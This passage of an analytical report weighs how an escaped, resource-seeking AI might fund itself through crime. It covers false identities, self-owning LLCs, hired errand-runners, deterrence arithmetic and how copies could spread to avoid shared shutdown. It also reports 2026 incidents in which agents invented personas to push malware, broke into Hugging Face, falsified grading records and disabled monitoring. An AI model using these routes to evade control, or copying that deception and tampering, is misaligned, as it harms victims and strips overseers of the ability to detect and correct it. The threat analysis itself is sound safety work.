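Some groups would be harder for an AI to join. Lusthaus finds that many cybercriminals work with people they know in person, sometimes in ordinary offices, partly because knowing what someone looks like gives his partners leverage over him. An AI can't give its partners that leverage. But some criminals might find an AI attractive as a partner because prosecutors can't offer it a lighter sentence for informing on them.

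Hiring human helpers would also bring back the risk of informers. If a technician knows where the servers are, the police can offer to let him go free in exchange for the address, so the AI would have to pay him for his loyalty or limit what he learns, as the bookmakers Reuter studied did with their staff.

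## Identity and legal personhood

A man who opens a bank account shows his passport, answers the clerk's questions and signs a contract that a court can enforce against him. To him this is one act of proving who he is, but it depends on several separate things that an AI would lack, some of them easier to replace than others.

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a user is allowed in, such as a password or a card number. A believable human presence is the impression of dealing with a real person, whether by email, on a video call or in person. Legal personhood is the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies have it, but programs don't. An AI might still use the legal personhood of others, for example by directing a company or paying someone to sign what it tells them to.

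### What each step requires

The early steps of a criminal business mostly require credentials and some communication. A ransomware gang logs in with a stolen password, and the victim pays in cryptocurrency to an address that anyone with the right key can use. Neither step requires the gang's legal name, but later steps require more identification.

| Step | What it usually requires |
|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | A stolen credential, or a software flaw and no credential at all |
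| Talking an employee into a payment | A believable presence, often only in writing |
| Receiving a ransom in coins | A cryptographic key |
| Receiving a bank transfer | An account in the name of a person or company that the bank has checked |
| Renting servers | A customer account and a way to pay |
| Leasing a building, employing staff openly, going to court | Legal personhood, and people who turn up |

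An AI could manage the first three steps without a name. Renting servers is a mixed case, because some hosting companies check their customers much less closely than banks do. The bank transfer is the first step that requires a legal person, and it is also where human criminals have the most trouble.

### Mules and merchant banks

Human criminals have legal names, but receiving stolen money under those names would make them easy for the police to catch, so they use money mules. The shortage of mules that Herley described limits how much they can take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has the passwords to 1,000 bank accounts holding $5,000 each. It has 20 mules, and each can pass on two transfers of $5,000 before the bank blocks the mule's account. The gang can then move $200,000 of the $5 million. Finding 20 more mules would double that amount, but stealing more passwords would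 add nothing, so an AI that was very good at stealing passwords would face the same limit.

Sellers who take card payments have a similar shortage. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues measured it in *Click Trajectories* (2011), which followed spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, using feeds from anti-spam companies and botnet programs they ran themselves. Their software visited the sites and grouped pages with similar content. They focused on medicines and herbal remedies, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and found that the 69,002 domains selling these belonged to only 45 affiliate programs and store brands.

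The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, because the card records show which bank collects the money for the seller. Of these, 76 were authorized, 56 led to a charge, and 49 were delivered.

Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, weighted by spam volume. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), the three were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis. The 95 percent figure is partly an extrapolation, because the researchers did not buy from every site and assumed that all sites of one program used the same bank. Their purchases turned up only two exceptions. They also left out pornography and gambling, which may have used other banks.

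Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But a spammer who loses a domain can buy another for under a dollar, and Levchenko and colleagues saw hosting that ignores complaints on offer for as little as $30 a month. A seller who loses his bank has to satisfy a new bank, a card network and usually a payment processor, which takes days or weeks. Some sellers can use a middleman's arrangements with a bank instead, but the researchers found no middleman who would open an account in less than five days, and these middlemen held back part of the money in case of problems. The team kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the team.

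The researchers suggested that American banks could refuse to settle certain payments with blacklisted banks. A few test purchases would be enough to update the blacklist faster than the sellers could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

An AI that sold goods by card would have to apply to the same few banks, and running more copies of itself would not shorten the wait. But these findings concern sellers whose customers wanted to pay by card in 2010. Ransomware gangs now avoid merchant banks by demanding cryptocurrency, and an AI could do the same.

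### False names

An AI without a legal name could use someone else's or invent one. LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that neither could ever be safe from discovery, because the real owner of the name may notice the fraud and an invented person has no past for an investigator to confirm. He adds that business partners expect to meet the same person again over the years. AI-generated faces and voices have improved a great deal since he wrote, so a video call is now weaker evidence that someone is human, but an invented person would still have no birth certificate.

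Criminals use false names anyway, because a name that will eventually fail can still be useful until then. How much the user loses when it fails depends on how much wealth they keep under it. Suppose an AI earns a return of 50 percent a year, as in the earlier examples, spreads its capital over many false names, and loses everything held under a name when someone discovers it. If each name has a 1 percent chance of discovery per month, about 89 percent of the names survive the year, and the AI's capital still grows by about 33 percent on average. At 5 percent per month, only 54 percent survive, and the capital shrinks by about a fifth. The AI breaks even at about 3.3 percent per month.

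Spreading the money over more names makes the losses steadier but no smaller on average. Even the steadiness depends on accounts being discovered independently, and accounts created by one program may resemble each other enough for a bank that spots one to find the rest. An AI could reduce the loss by spending money as soon as it arrived, for instance on server time, but it would then have no savings.

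In July 2026 a model invented people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on two simulated networks. The models had internet access, and their developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

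In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes from the institute's technical report, describes how the agent opened a GitHub account, proposed the change, and wrote to the project's two maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. The agent then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the supposed reviewer for the independent check.

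A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the episode did any real harm. The agent obtained credentials easily, since GitHub gave it accounts, but its invented people failed to convince one suspicious reader. No step required legal personhood, so the case doesn't show whether an AI could open a bank account or sign a lease. An agent also left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An AI with many copies can therefore pass false identities from a copy that stops to the next one, while a human impostor can do this only with a partner he trusts.

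The institute could not say whether the model thought the people were real. The internet access and missing filters also make the test a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

### Coins, accomplices and errands

An AI can hold wealth in cryptocurrency without a name, because whoever has the key controls the coins, but it is more limited in what it can buy with them. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's data and collects ransoms in bitcoin. The program could commit the crime and receive the money unaided, but it could not lease a building, open a bank account, sue anyone, or order from Amazon and have the goods shipped. He concludes that it would be confined to the underworld, like other criminals who have no company to act through.

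This claim is too strong for an AI that mainly wants computing power, which it might rent with cryptocurrency. However, the companies that issue some coins can freeze them, as they did after the theft from Binance in October 2026. An AI could use only coins that have no issuer, but it might then have to exchange them for something its suppliers accept, and the larger exchanges check identities.

A willing human collaborator would solve most of these problems. He has a name, a face and perhaps a clean record, and he can open the account and sign the lease. Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" depends on such people. But the property would legally be his, and like the illegal firms that Reuter studied, the AI could not go to court if he decided to keep it. It could pay him enough to stay, or divide its property among several people so that no one person could take much. Both are expensive, and the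 second means that more people know something about the operation.

An AI might instead hire unwitting workers. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents can already commit physical crimes by hiring people for small jobs on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Each worker would see only their own job and might not know it was part of a crime. In that case the worker would have no criminal intent, and the law doesn't recognize intent in an AI, so it might be unclear who was responsible.

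Krook's example of such a market is RentAHuman, a site where AI agents post jobs for people. Its listings have included taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent posted a job to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook describes the site as opaque, and some of its users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that someone can build such a market than that one works.

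People who don't know about the crime are cheap to hire, because they don't ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prison. They can run errands in person for the AI, but a shop assistant who collects a parcel for $30 has not given it a legal identity to use. If an errand involves opening a bank account in his own name, he becomes a money mule, and the bank will examine the account as it would any other mule's. He also has no reason to keep quiet if a detective asks who sent him.

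The scheme is also circular. Krook notes that an agent can use the freelance sites only if a human user has given it card details or a login. An AI acting for itself has no such user, so it would have to steal these or find a site that accepts cryptocurrency. Hiring people for errands is therefore a poor way to get a foothold, though it could be useful to an AI that already has money and an account.

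### Companies that nobody owns

A company would give the AI a legal person that lasts beyond a single task and does not belong to an accomplice. The American limited liability company (LLC) looks especially suitable because its owners can set up its management almost however they like. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that this management does not have to involve human decisions.

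Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an LLC's operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company runs, can give legal force to a program's output. Some agreements already do this in a small way by letting software calculate an owner's pay with a formula that no one fully understands. An agreement could leave every decision to a program. If the last human member then withdrew, the program would control a company with no members.

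Most lawyers would at first think that an LLC without members ceases to exist. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set by the operating agreement. Matthew Scherer, who writes about law and AI, objected in 2017 that under both the New York statute and the uniform act, an LLC can exist without members only briefly. LoPucki also finds Bayern's reading questionable.

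But Bayern had a second construction, which does not depend on that reading:

1. A person sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put a program in control.
2. The person makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. The person withdraws from both.

Each company now has exactly one member, the other company, so the rule about companies without members never applies. LoPucki accepts that this works. He also tried something similar with an ordinary corporation, which normally has a board of human directors. He registered BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a charter stating that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing. LoPucki concludes that Delaware law does not require any human in a corporation's management, though a filing office's acceptance is weaker evidence than a court ruling would be.

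A court might refuse to accept this arrangement, but Bayern asks how the question would ever reach one. Suppose a woman sells her house to an LLC that a robot runs. The LLC does not have to show her its operating agreement, and once she has her money she has little to complain about. This argument is persuasive as long as the company pays its bills. If it cheats someone or holds stolen money, a creditor or prosecutor will have good reason to investigate who controls it. A resource-seeking AI's company would be much more likely than most to do one or the other.

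The construction also starts with a person, who sets up the companies and leaves. LoPucki calls this person the initiator and thinks people would take the role for many reasons, including philanthropy, terrorism and curiosity. An escaped AI would have to persuade or deceive someone, or file the papers under a false name without being caught. It might have to do this only once, because its first company could set up a second without another human founder. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on.

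### Does a company add anything to an accomplice?

Bayern himself thinks these companies make little practical difference, because everyone accepts LLCs with a single member, and one cooperating person could authorize a program to run such a company anyway. On paper that person could change the operating agreement, but another contract could forbid it.

LoPucki disagrees for three reasons. A program might be more ruthless than any human controller, since even a very unscrupulous person has limits. It would be harder to deter. It could also replicate itself by forming another company and putting a copy in charge, whereas a person who wants independent copies of a business has to recruit someone trustworthy to run each one.

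The point about ruthlessness assumes that the human is really in control. A man who signs papers for a monthly fee and believes the company trades in spare parts restrains the program very little, and Bayern was describing someone much like him. LoPucki's point about replication is harder to answer. Forming a company can take as little as an hour in Delaware, which charged $1,000 for that service, and can cost as little as $70 elsewhere. If one accomplice fronted for fifty companies, a court could treat them all as one, and his arrest would expose them all. If each company had its own accomplice, the program would have to find and watch fifty people.

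LoPucki also suggests that replication is a hedge against changes in the law. If ten jurisdictions each have a 90 percent chance of banning program-controlled companies, a program with a copy in all ten would keep one copy on average. If the jurisdictions decide independently, however, there is about a 35 percent chance that it would lose all ten.

Having the two LLCs own each other also offers some protection against theft by an accomplice. If he were the company's only member, he could take over the company and everything it owns. When the LLCs own each other, he is at most an employee, and the company could in principle sue him for what he takes. For an AI, this might be the most valuable thing a company provides, as long as its business is lawful enough to withstand a court's scrutiny. A company that lived on ransoms would have no more legal recourse than any other illegal firm.

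A company also makes it easier to send people in person. LoPucki notes that business partners are used to dealing with whoever a firm sends, so a changing series of hired people causes less suspicion than a private individual whose appearance changes at every meeting. The errands that Krook describes could be divided this way, with one person attending the meeting and another inspecting the warehouse. Each would witness part of the business but probably not learn who ran it.

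### The law since 2018

LoPucki worried most that governments did not know who controlled the companies they registered. Most American states did not ask for this information, so they could not give it to the police. A bill that would have required companies to identify the people who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it was unlikely to pass.

Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, and the reporting rule took effect in 2024. But in March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury's office for financial crime, exempted all companies formed in the United States. The rule now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in the country. For companies formed in the United States, LoPucki's description is therefore roughly accurate again with respect to federal reporting. Banks have a separate duty to find out who is behind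 a company that wants an account, so an AI's company would probably first face serious questions when it tried to open one.

Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem. Tennessee's legislature passed such a bill in the spring of 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and the governor signed it in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March, but it seems not to have become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026), published in June, described an act on technology in schools as one of the few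 exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules.

These laws against AI personhood have little to do with runaway AI. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to keep companies from blaming their accidents on software, and a Washington State bill listed AI alongside atmospheric gases and the weather after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. Idaho's statute, as *Idaho Legislation* quotes it, says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" and does not change the status of existing companies. Bayern's construction does not require granting the program personhood, because the LLC is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions.

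The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. As introduced, the bill would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar them from owning property of any kind, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system held would count as belonging to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Authorities who found an escaped AI's money would therefore know whom to treat as its owner, which might well be the company the AI had escaped from.

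Even this would be hard to apply to a company formed in another state. By long-standing practice, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal affairs wherever it does business. Bayern relies on this when he says that one permissive jurisdiction is probably enough. Ohio would also have to find out that a program was in charge, which a company could hide by naming a human manager.

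The rules on payments and contracts likewise assume that a program acts for a person or company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no human has reviewed, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. The systems that Visa and Mastercard announced in 2025 for purchases by AI agents work through a cardholder's account. An honest agent booking a flight for its user can easily work within these arrangements, but an AI that acts for nobody could use them only by pretending to act for somebody or by acting for its own LLC.

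### A cost, a delay or a barrier

How much an AI loses by having no legal name depends on what it wants to buy. Computing power is the easiest thing to get without one, since the AI can hijack machines, rent servers with cryptocurrency or use stolen accounts. Each method has drawbacks, so the AI would grow more slowly than one would expect from its earnings. Human gangs face many of the same drawbacks, because a criminal's own passport is of little use for receiving stolen money. A ransomware gang and an AI that both live on cryptocurrency are in a similar position until the gang's members want to buy things that require a legal name, such as houses.

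Lacking a legal identity could be most dangerous to an AI at the very beginning, when it might run out of money before it can earn any. A person with no money can open an account with a passport, take an honest job, and use the wages to start a criminal career. An AI first has to find a substitute for legal identity, and it may be paying for a server while it looks. Running the server from the earlier example for the five days that the fastest payment middlemen needed in 2011 would cost $2,880, almost three times the $1,000 that the AI started with. The AI could avoid that bill by storing its weights somewhere cheap and shutting down, but it would then need a person or program to restart it. Delay is less of a threat to an AI that runs unnoticed on its developer's servers, since the developer pays for them.

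Factories, laboratories and licensed businesses are the hardest assets for an AI to acquire. Inspectors, insurers and banks repeatedly check who is responsible for them over many years, and LoPucki thought false identities could not survive that kind of scrutiny. An AI with no human help would probably fail. It might succeed with a few cooperative people, who could sit on the board and answer inspectors' questions while it ran the company behind the scenes, but those people could also shut it out of the company.

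## Detection, punishment and deterrence

"Getting caught" can mean that somebody notices money is missing, that investigators identify the thief, that a court punishes the thief, or that the thefts stop. Each can happen without the others. Ransomware gangs reveal their attacks to victims in order to demand payment. Police identified LockBit's leader and seized its servers in 2024, but the group was still naming victims two years later.

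An AI thief is more complicated to identify than a human one. A company that loses money to a resource-seeking AI might blame a ransomware gang, and the AI would face only the usual response to a gang. Investigators would have to find out that the thief was an AI and which model it was. A model can't go to prison, and it is unclear what would count as punishing it. Stopping it might also require finding every copy.

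Fear of punishment has shaped the record of human cybercrime. If an AI had less to fear than a criminal, it could attempt things that criminals have been afraid to try, and the record would understate what it might do. If it had more to fear, it might leave alone money that criminals regularly take.

### Becker's model

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated an offender like anyone else who chooses between a safe occupation and a risky one. In its simplest form, his model says that a crime pays if

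G > p × F

G is the gain from the crime, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the offender, and F is the penalty, with prison time converted into money. If a theft brings in $10,000 and the thief has a 10 percent chance of being caught and punished, any penalty above $100,000 should deter him.

The authorities can raise either the chance that an offender is punished or the size of the punishment. A 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million both cost an offender $10,000 on average, but they may not deter equally well. Becker noted a common view among people with experience of the courts that catching more offenders deters crime better than punishing them more harshly. In his model, this is true of offenders who like risk, because they prefer a small chance of a large loss to a larger chance of a smaller loss when the average loss is the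 same.

Becker's formula does not depend on shame or dread, so it applies to any actor that weighs losses against gains. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough to explain crimes that arise when AI agents interact. The main difficulty in applying Becker's theory to an AI is defining F, the punishment.

### DarkSide's apology

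Criminals can lower both p and F by choosing victims that the authorities care less about. The ransomware group DarkSide, which relied on affiliates as LockBit did, restricted its targets from the start. It said it would not attack hospitals, schools or charities, and its software checked for Russian and related languages to avoid computers in the former Soviet Union, where the local police might otherwise have investigated.

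In May 2021 an attack with DarkSide's software led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers queued for gasoline, and the FBI publicly blamed DarkSide. The group then posted a statement saying "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". According to Threatpost, the group also promised to check every company its partners wanted to attack, "to avoid social consequences in the future". Experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021) took the statement as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong.

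Other criminals were alarmed too. That same week the Russian-language forum XSS banned ransomware advertisements and complained about the publicity. DarkSide told its partners that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. In June the US Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. A group called BlackMatter, which many researchers considered to be DarkSide under a new name, appeared in July. It listed pipelines and refineries among the targets it would not attack.

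The apology may have been insincere, as the title of RAND's *Is DarkSide Really Sorry?* (2021) suggests. Gangs often break such promises. LockBit did so over the children's hospital, and BlackMatter attacked an American farm cooperative within months. DarkSide's change of targets is better evidence than its words, because a gang that avoids pipelines gives up some large ransoms.

Criminals may have stayed away from power partly by choice. They could have attacked more pipelines, but DarkSide lost its name, its servers and most of the ransom in the response to one such attack. An AI that cared less about attracting attention might attack victims that cautious gangs avoid. This weakens the argument that what criminals have done is an upper bound on what such an AI could do.

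### LoPucki on programs that nobody controls

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki calls companies run by programs "harder to catch and impossible to punish". To stop an ordinary company from breaking the law, a government can threaten to jail the person who controls it. If the company's conduct is abhorrent but legal, that person's friends, relatives and colleagues can press him to change course. Neither kind of pressure works on a company with no human controller. In LoPucki's examples, someone who attempts a coup or bombs a restaurant risks his own life, while a program risks only the resources it spends on the plan.

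LoPucki claims that a program would be more ruthless because it could fully understand how its actions hurt people and not care, unless its makers had explicitly or implicitly given it sympathy. That indifference would remove a restraint that works on most people before the police become involved. But LoPucki was writing in 2018, before companies trained language models on human writing and taught them to refuse harmful requests. Such models may have scruples, although they may not be reliable.

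In his account, replication makes a program harder to destroy. If it has copies running companies in three jurisdictions, a court can dissolve one company and seize the assets of another without affecting the third. The program could also set up a copy abroad and dissolve the original company. A human controller would have to move abroad in person to escape the same court.

LoPucki says that nobody can deter such a program from its goal, but he allows that it may be possible to deter it from a particular means of reaching that goal. Theft is a means for most resource-seeking AIs. An AI has a reason not to steal if stealing is likely to leave it with less money, whatever it wants the money for. LoPucki's claim that the program risks only what it spends on a plan also assumes that the authorities respond to that plan and leave the rest of the program's business alone.

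### What exposure could cost an AI

People would probably treat an AI caught stealing money differently from an ordinary thief. They might delete every copy they could find. A convicted hacker keeps his skills and may return to crime after prison, but a deleted model cannot come back unless somebody has kept its weights. The developer might also retrain the model or its successors to pursue different goals. For an AI that aimed to have later models continue its project, this could be worse than losing a few copies. Software companies would fix the flaws it had exploited, and none of its copies could then use them. Tyler's point that governments restrict anything that grows too powerful would apply more strongly to an AI at large than to a gang.

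Under Becker's formula, whether a crime is worthwhile for the AI depends heavily on which of these losses it expects. In the table, a crime brings in $100,000 and the chance of capture is 5 percent.

| What the offender loses if caught | Average loss | What the crime is worth | Chance of capture at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of $1 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| One copy that costs $1,000 to replace | $50 | $99,950 | None |
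| Total holdings of $50 million | $2.5 million | −$2.4 million | 0.2% |

LoPucki's program is in the second row, where the crime is profitable even if capture is certain. An AI that would lose everything if caught is in the third row and should avoid the crime even if its chance of capture is only 1 percent. If that chance is 5 percent, it should refuse $100,000 crimes once it has more than $2 million to lose. An AI that has just escaped with almost nothing might therefore take risks that it would refuse later, unless it highly valued what it expected to become.

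For an AI, p should be the chance that investigators identify it as an AI. If every theft is noticed but people nearly always blame human criminals, an AI with $50 million might keep stealing, because each theft would be profitable as long as the chance of identification stayed below 0.2 percent. Such an AI would have good reason to behave like an ordinary ransomware gang and to avoid targets that draw as much attention as the pipeline company DarkSide attacked.

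Small risks also add up over repeated crimes. If each crime carries a 5 percent chance of capture, an offender who commits 14 crimes is more likely than not to be caught at least once. If 100 copies of an AI commit one crime each, the chance that none is caught is about 0.6 percent. If each capture removes only one copy, this hardly matters, because the AI would lose about five copies and take in up to $10 million. But if one capture exposes all the copies, the AI will almost certainly lose everything.

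An AI that expects to lose everything anyway has less reason to be careful. Suppose the AI with $50 million can use the $100,000 immediately, but thinks people will probably find and delete it this year whatever it does. The crime then costs it something only if it would otherwise have survived, so the crime is worthwhile again if the AI puts its chance of survival below 4 percent. A threat of deletion deters an AI only if the AI believes that good behavior will improve its chances of survival.

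### Shared exposure

Many separate gangs have committed cybercrimes, and when the police catch one, most of the others carry on. Copies of one AI model may not be independent in this way.

If 100 independent gangs each have a 20 percent chance per year of going out of business, each has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of lasting ten years. About 11 of them should still be operating at the end, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 86,000. If 100 copies of an AI face the same yearly risk but are always shut down together, there is an 11 percent chance that all 100 last ten years and an 89 percent chance that none do.

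The average number of survivors is the same in both cases. But there are always some criminal gangs that have lasted, and their survival doesn't show that one particular AI would last too.

In practice the risk to copies would be partly shared. Suppose each copy still has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, but 5 percentage points of the 20 percent risk come from events that would expose every copy, and the rest falls on each copy separately. Over ten years, there is about a 40 percent chance that a shared event wipes out all the copies. If no shared event happens, about 18 of the 100 copies will be left.

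An AI would probably do better than that because it could replace copies that were lost one at a time. Separate losses would cost it money but not endanger it, and its survival would depend almost entirely on the risk its copies share. So the AI would have a further reason to keep its copies in separate groups, and also to run them on different companies' servers and use different methods in different places. But copies that work apart can't easily share tools and discoveries, and that sharing is one of the main advantages of having copies.

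### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. Each had to break into a piece of software and bring back a code as proof. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

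OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other through a message board they improvised inside a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing the test.

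Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct code for any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper about the test and believed that a grader would look through the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, not to make money. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the code.

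People noticed parts of this long before anyone understood it. The first message on an earlier board dates from May 12. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who later needed it. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic brought down the software store. When engineers rebuilt it, they wiped the board without knowing it existed, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes. The agents had a new board within days.

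Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, cut off access on July 13 and reported the matter to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack but that nobody yet knew which model it ran on. Hugging Face had therefore stopped the agents on its own systems before anyone identified them, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI investigated after an alert on July 19 and connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made this public on July 21, ten weeks after the first message.

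The attack also shows that copies of an AI can stop working simultaneously. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board then dropped sharply, before Hugging Face had locked anyone out.

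### What followed

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model behind most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so this one decision removed nearly the whole group. OpenAI also paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and repaired weaknesses in its systems. It began training new models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of its most capable models during tests, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. OpenAI believes these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

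This response was much larger than most thieves face, even though nobody had stolen any money. It supports the view that an AI has more to lose from exposure than a criminal does, at least while its developer still holds the weights. If the agents had copied the model to outside machines, OpenAI's quarantine would not have affected those copies, though the repairs and stricter monitoring would still have made some of the agents' methods useless.

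Any legal punishment will fall on the company. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

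A fine on OpenAI can't deter an agent that has no stake in OpenAI's money, but it may still reduce attacks by giving the company a reason to watch its agents more closely. In Becker's terms, the fine raises the agents' probability of being caught (p) but doesn't change their punishment (F).

### Did the agents fear detection?

The agents often tried to get around automated security checks that blocked them, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. One agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious software change. Another considered not sharing a method because heavy use might lead someone to fix the flaw. But most posted their plans on a board that OpenAI's staff could have read if they had known where to look.

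The agents were much more worried about the grader. At least 20 percent of those whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated grader. The agents had the correct code for days but didn't use it because they expected the grader to disqualify them.

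This looks like the kind of deterrence Becker described. The agents gave up an easy gain because they thought they were too likely to be caught. But they were deterred from only one means, as LoPucki would have predicted. They kept pursuing the same goal by breaking into another company, so the imaginary grader made their conduct worse.

Agents that thought they had already lost took the greatest risks. Once an agent had seen the code by improper means, the others called it "poisoned", and recruiters argued that it had nothing to lose by volunteering for a dangerous experiment. The economist George Stigler made a related argument about human criminals in 1970, that someone who has committed a small crime has no reason to stop there if a large one carries the same penalty. If people always delete an AI after its first offense, an AI that has committed one may reason the same way.

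Some agents held back for reasons other than fear. A few refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. One asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and another vetoed the request as social engineering. But these scruples seldom changed what the agents did. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it. None of the agents METR studied tried to alert a human.

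The case is weak evidence about an AI with long-term plans. Each agent had a limited computing budget for one task, so a response a week later could do it little harm. An AI saving money for a ten-year project would have more to lose and might hide much more carefully. Behavior also depends heavily on the conditions in which a model runs. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software that they have in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100.

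The investigation could also have missed better concealment. METR looked almost entirely at one week, could not question the main model, and relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. According to Boone, the California complaint cites a later disclosure by OpenAI, from October 2026, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This does not show that the agents were afraid of punishment.

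Later models may learn from what happened to this one. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* worried that shutting the model away could teach future AIs not to get caught. Becker's formula gives this worry some support. Reducing the chance of capture from 5 to 4 percent is worth $10,000 to an offender who faces a $1 million penalty, but $500,000 to one who would lose $50 million. A severe response therefore gives an AI more reason to behave well and also more reason to hide. If developers later report fewer break-ins, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether their models have learned to behave well or to hide.

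## How far crime can scale: victims, defenders and what money can buy

Nobody publishes a figure for what cybercriminals earn. The FBI adds up the losses victims report, and companies that trace cryptocurrency add up the ransoms and stolen coins they can find. Readers can easily mistake either sum for the criminals' income, and then for what an AI could expect to make.

### Losses, takings and profits

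Victims reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85 percent of these losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with an average loss of about $121,000, and only 3,611 complaints of ransomware.

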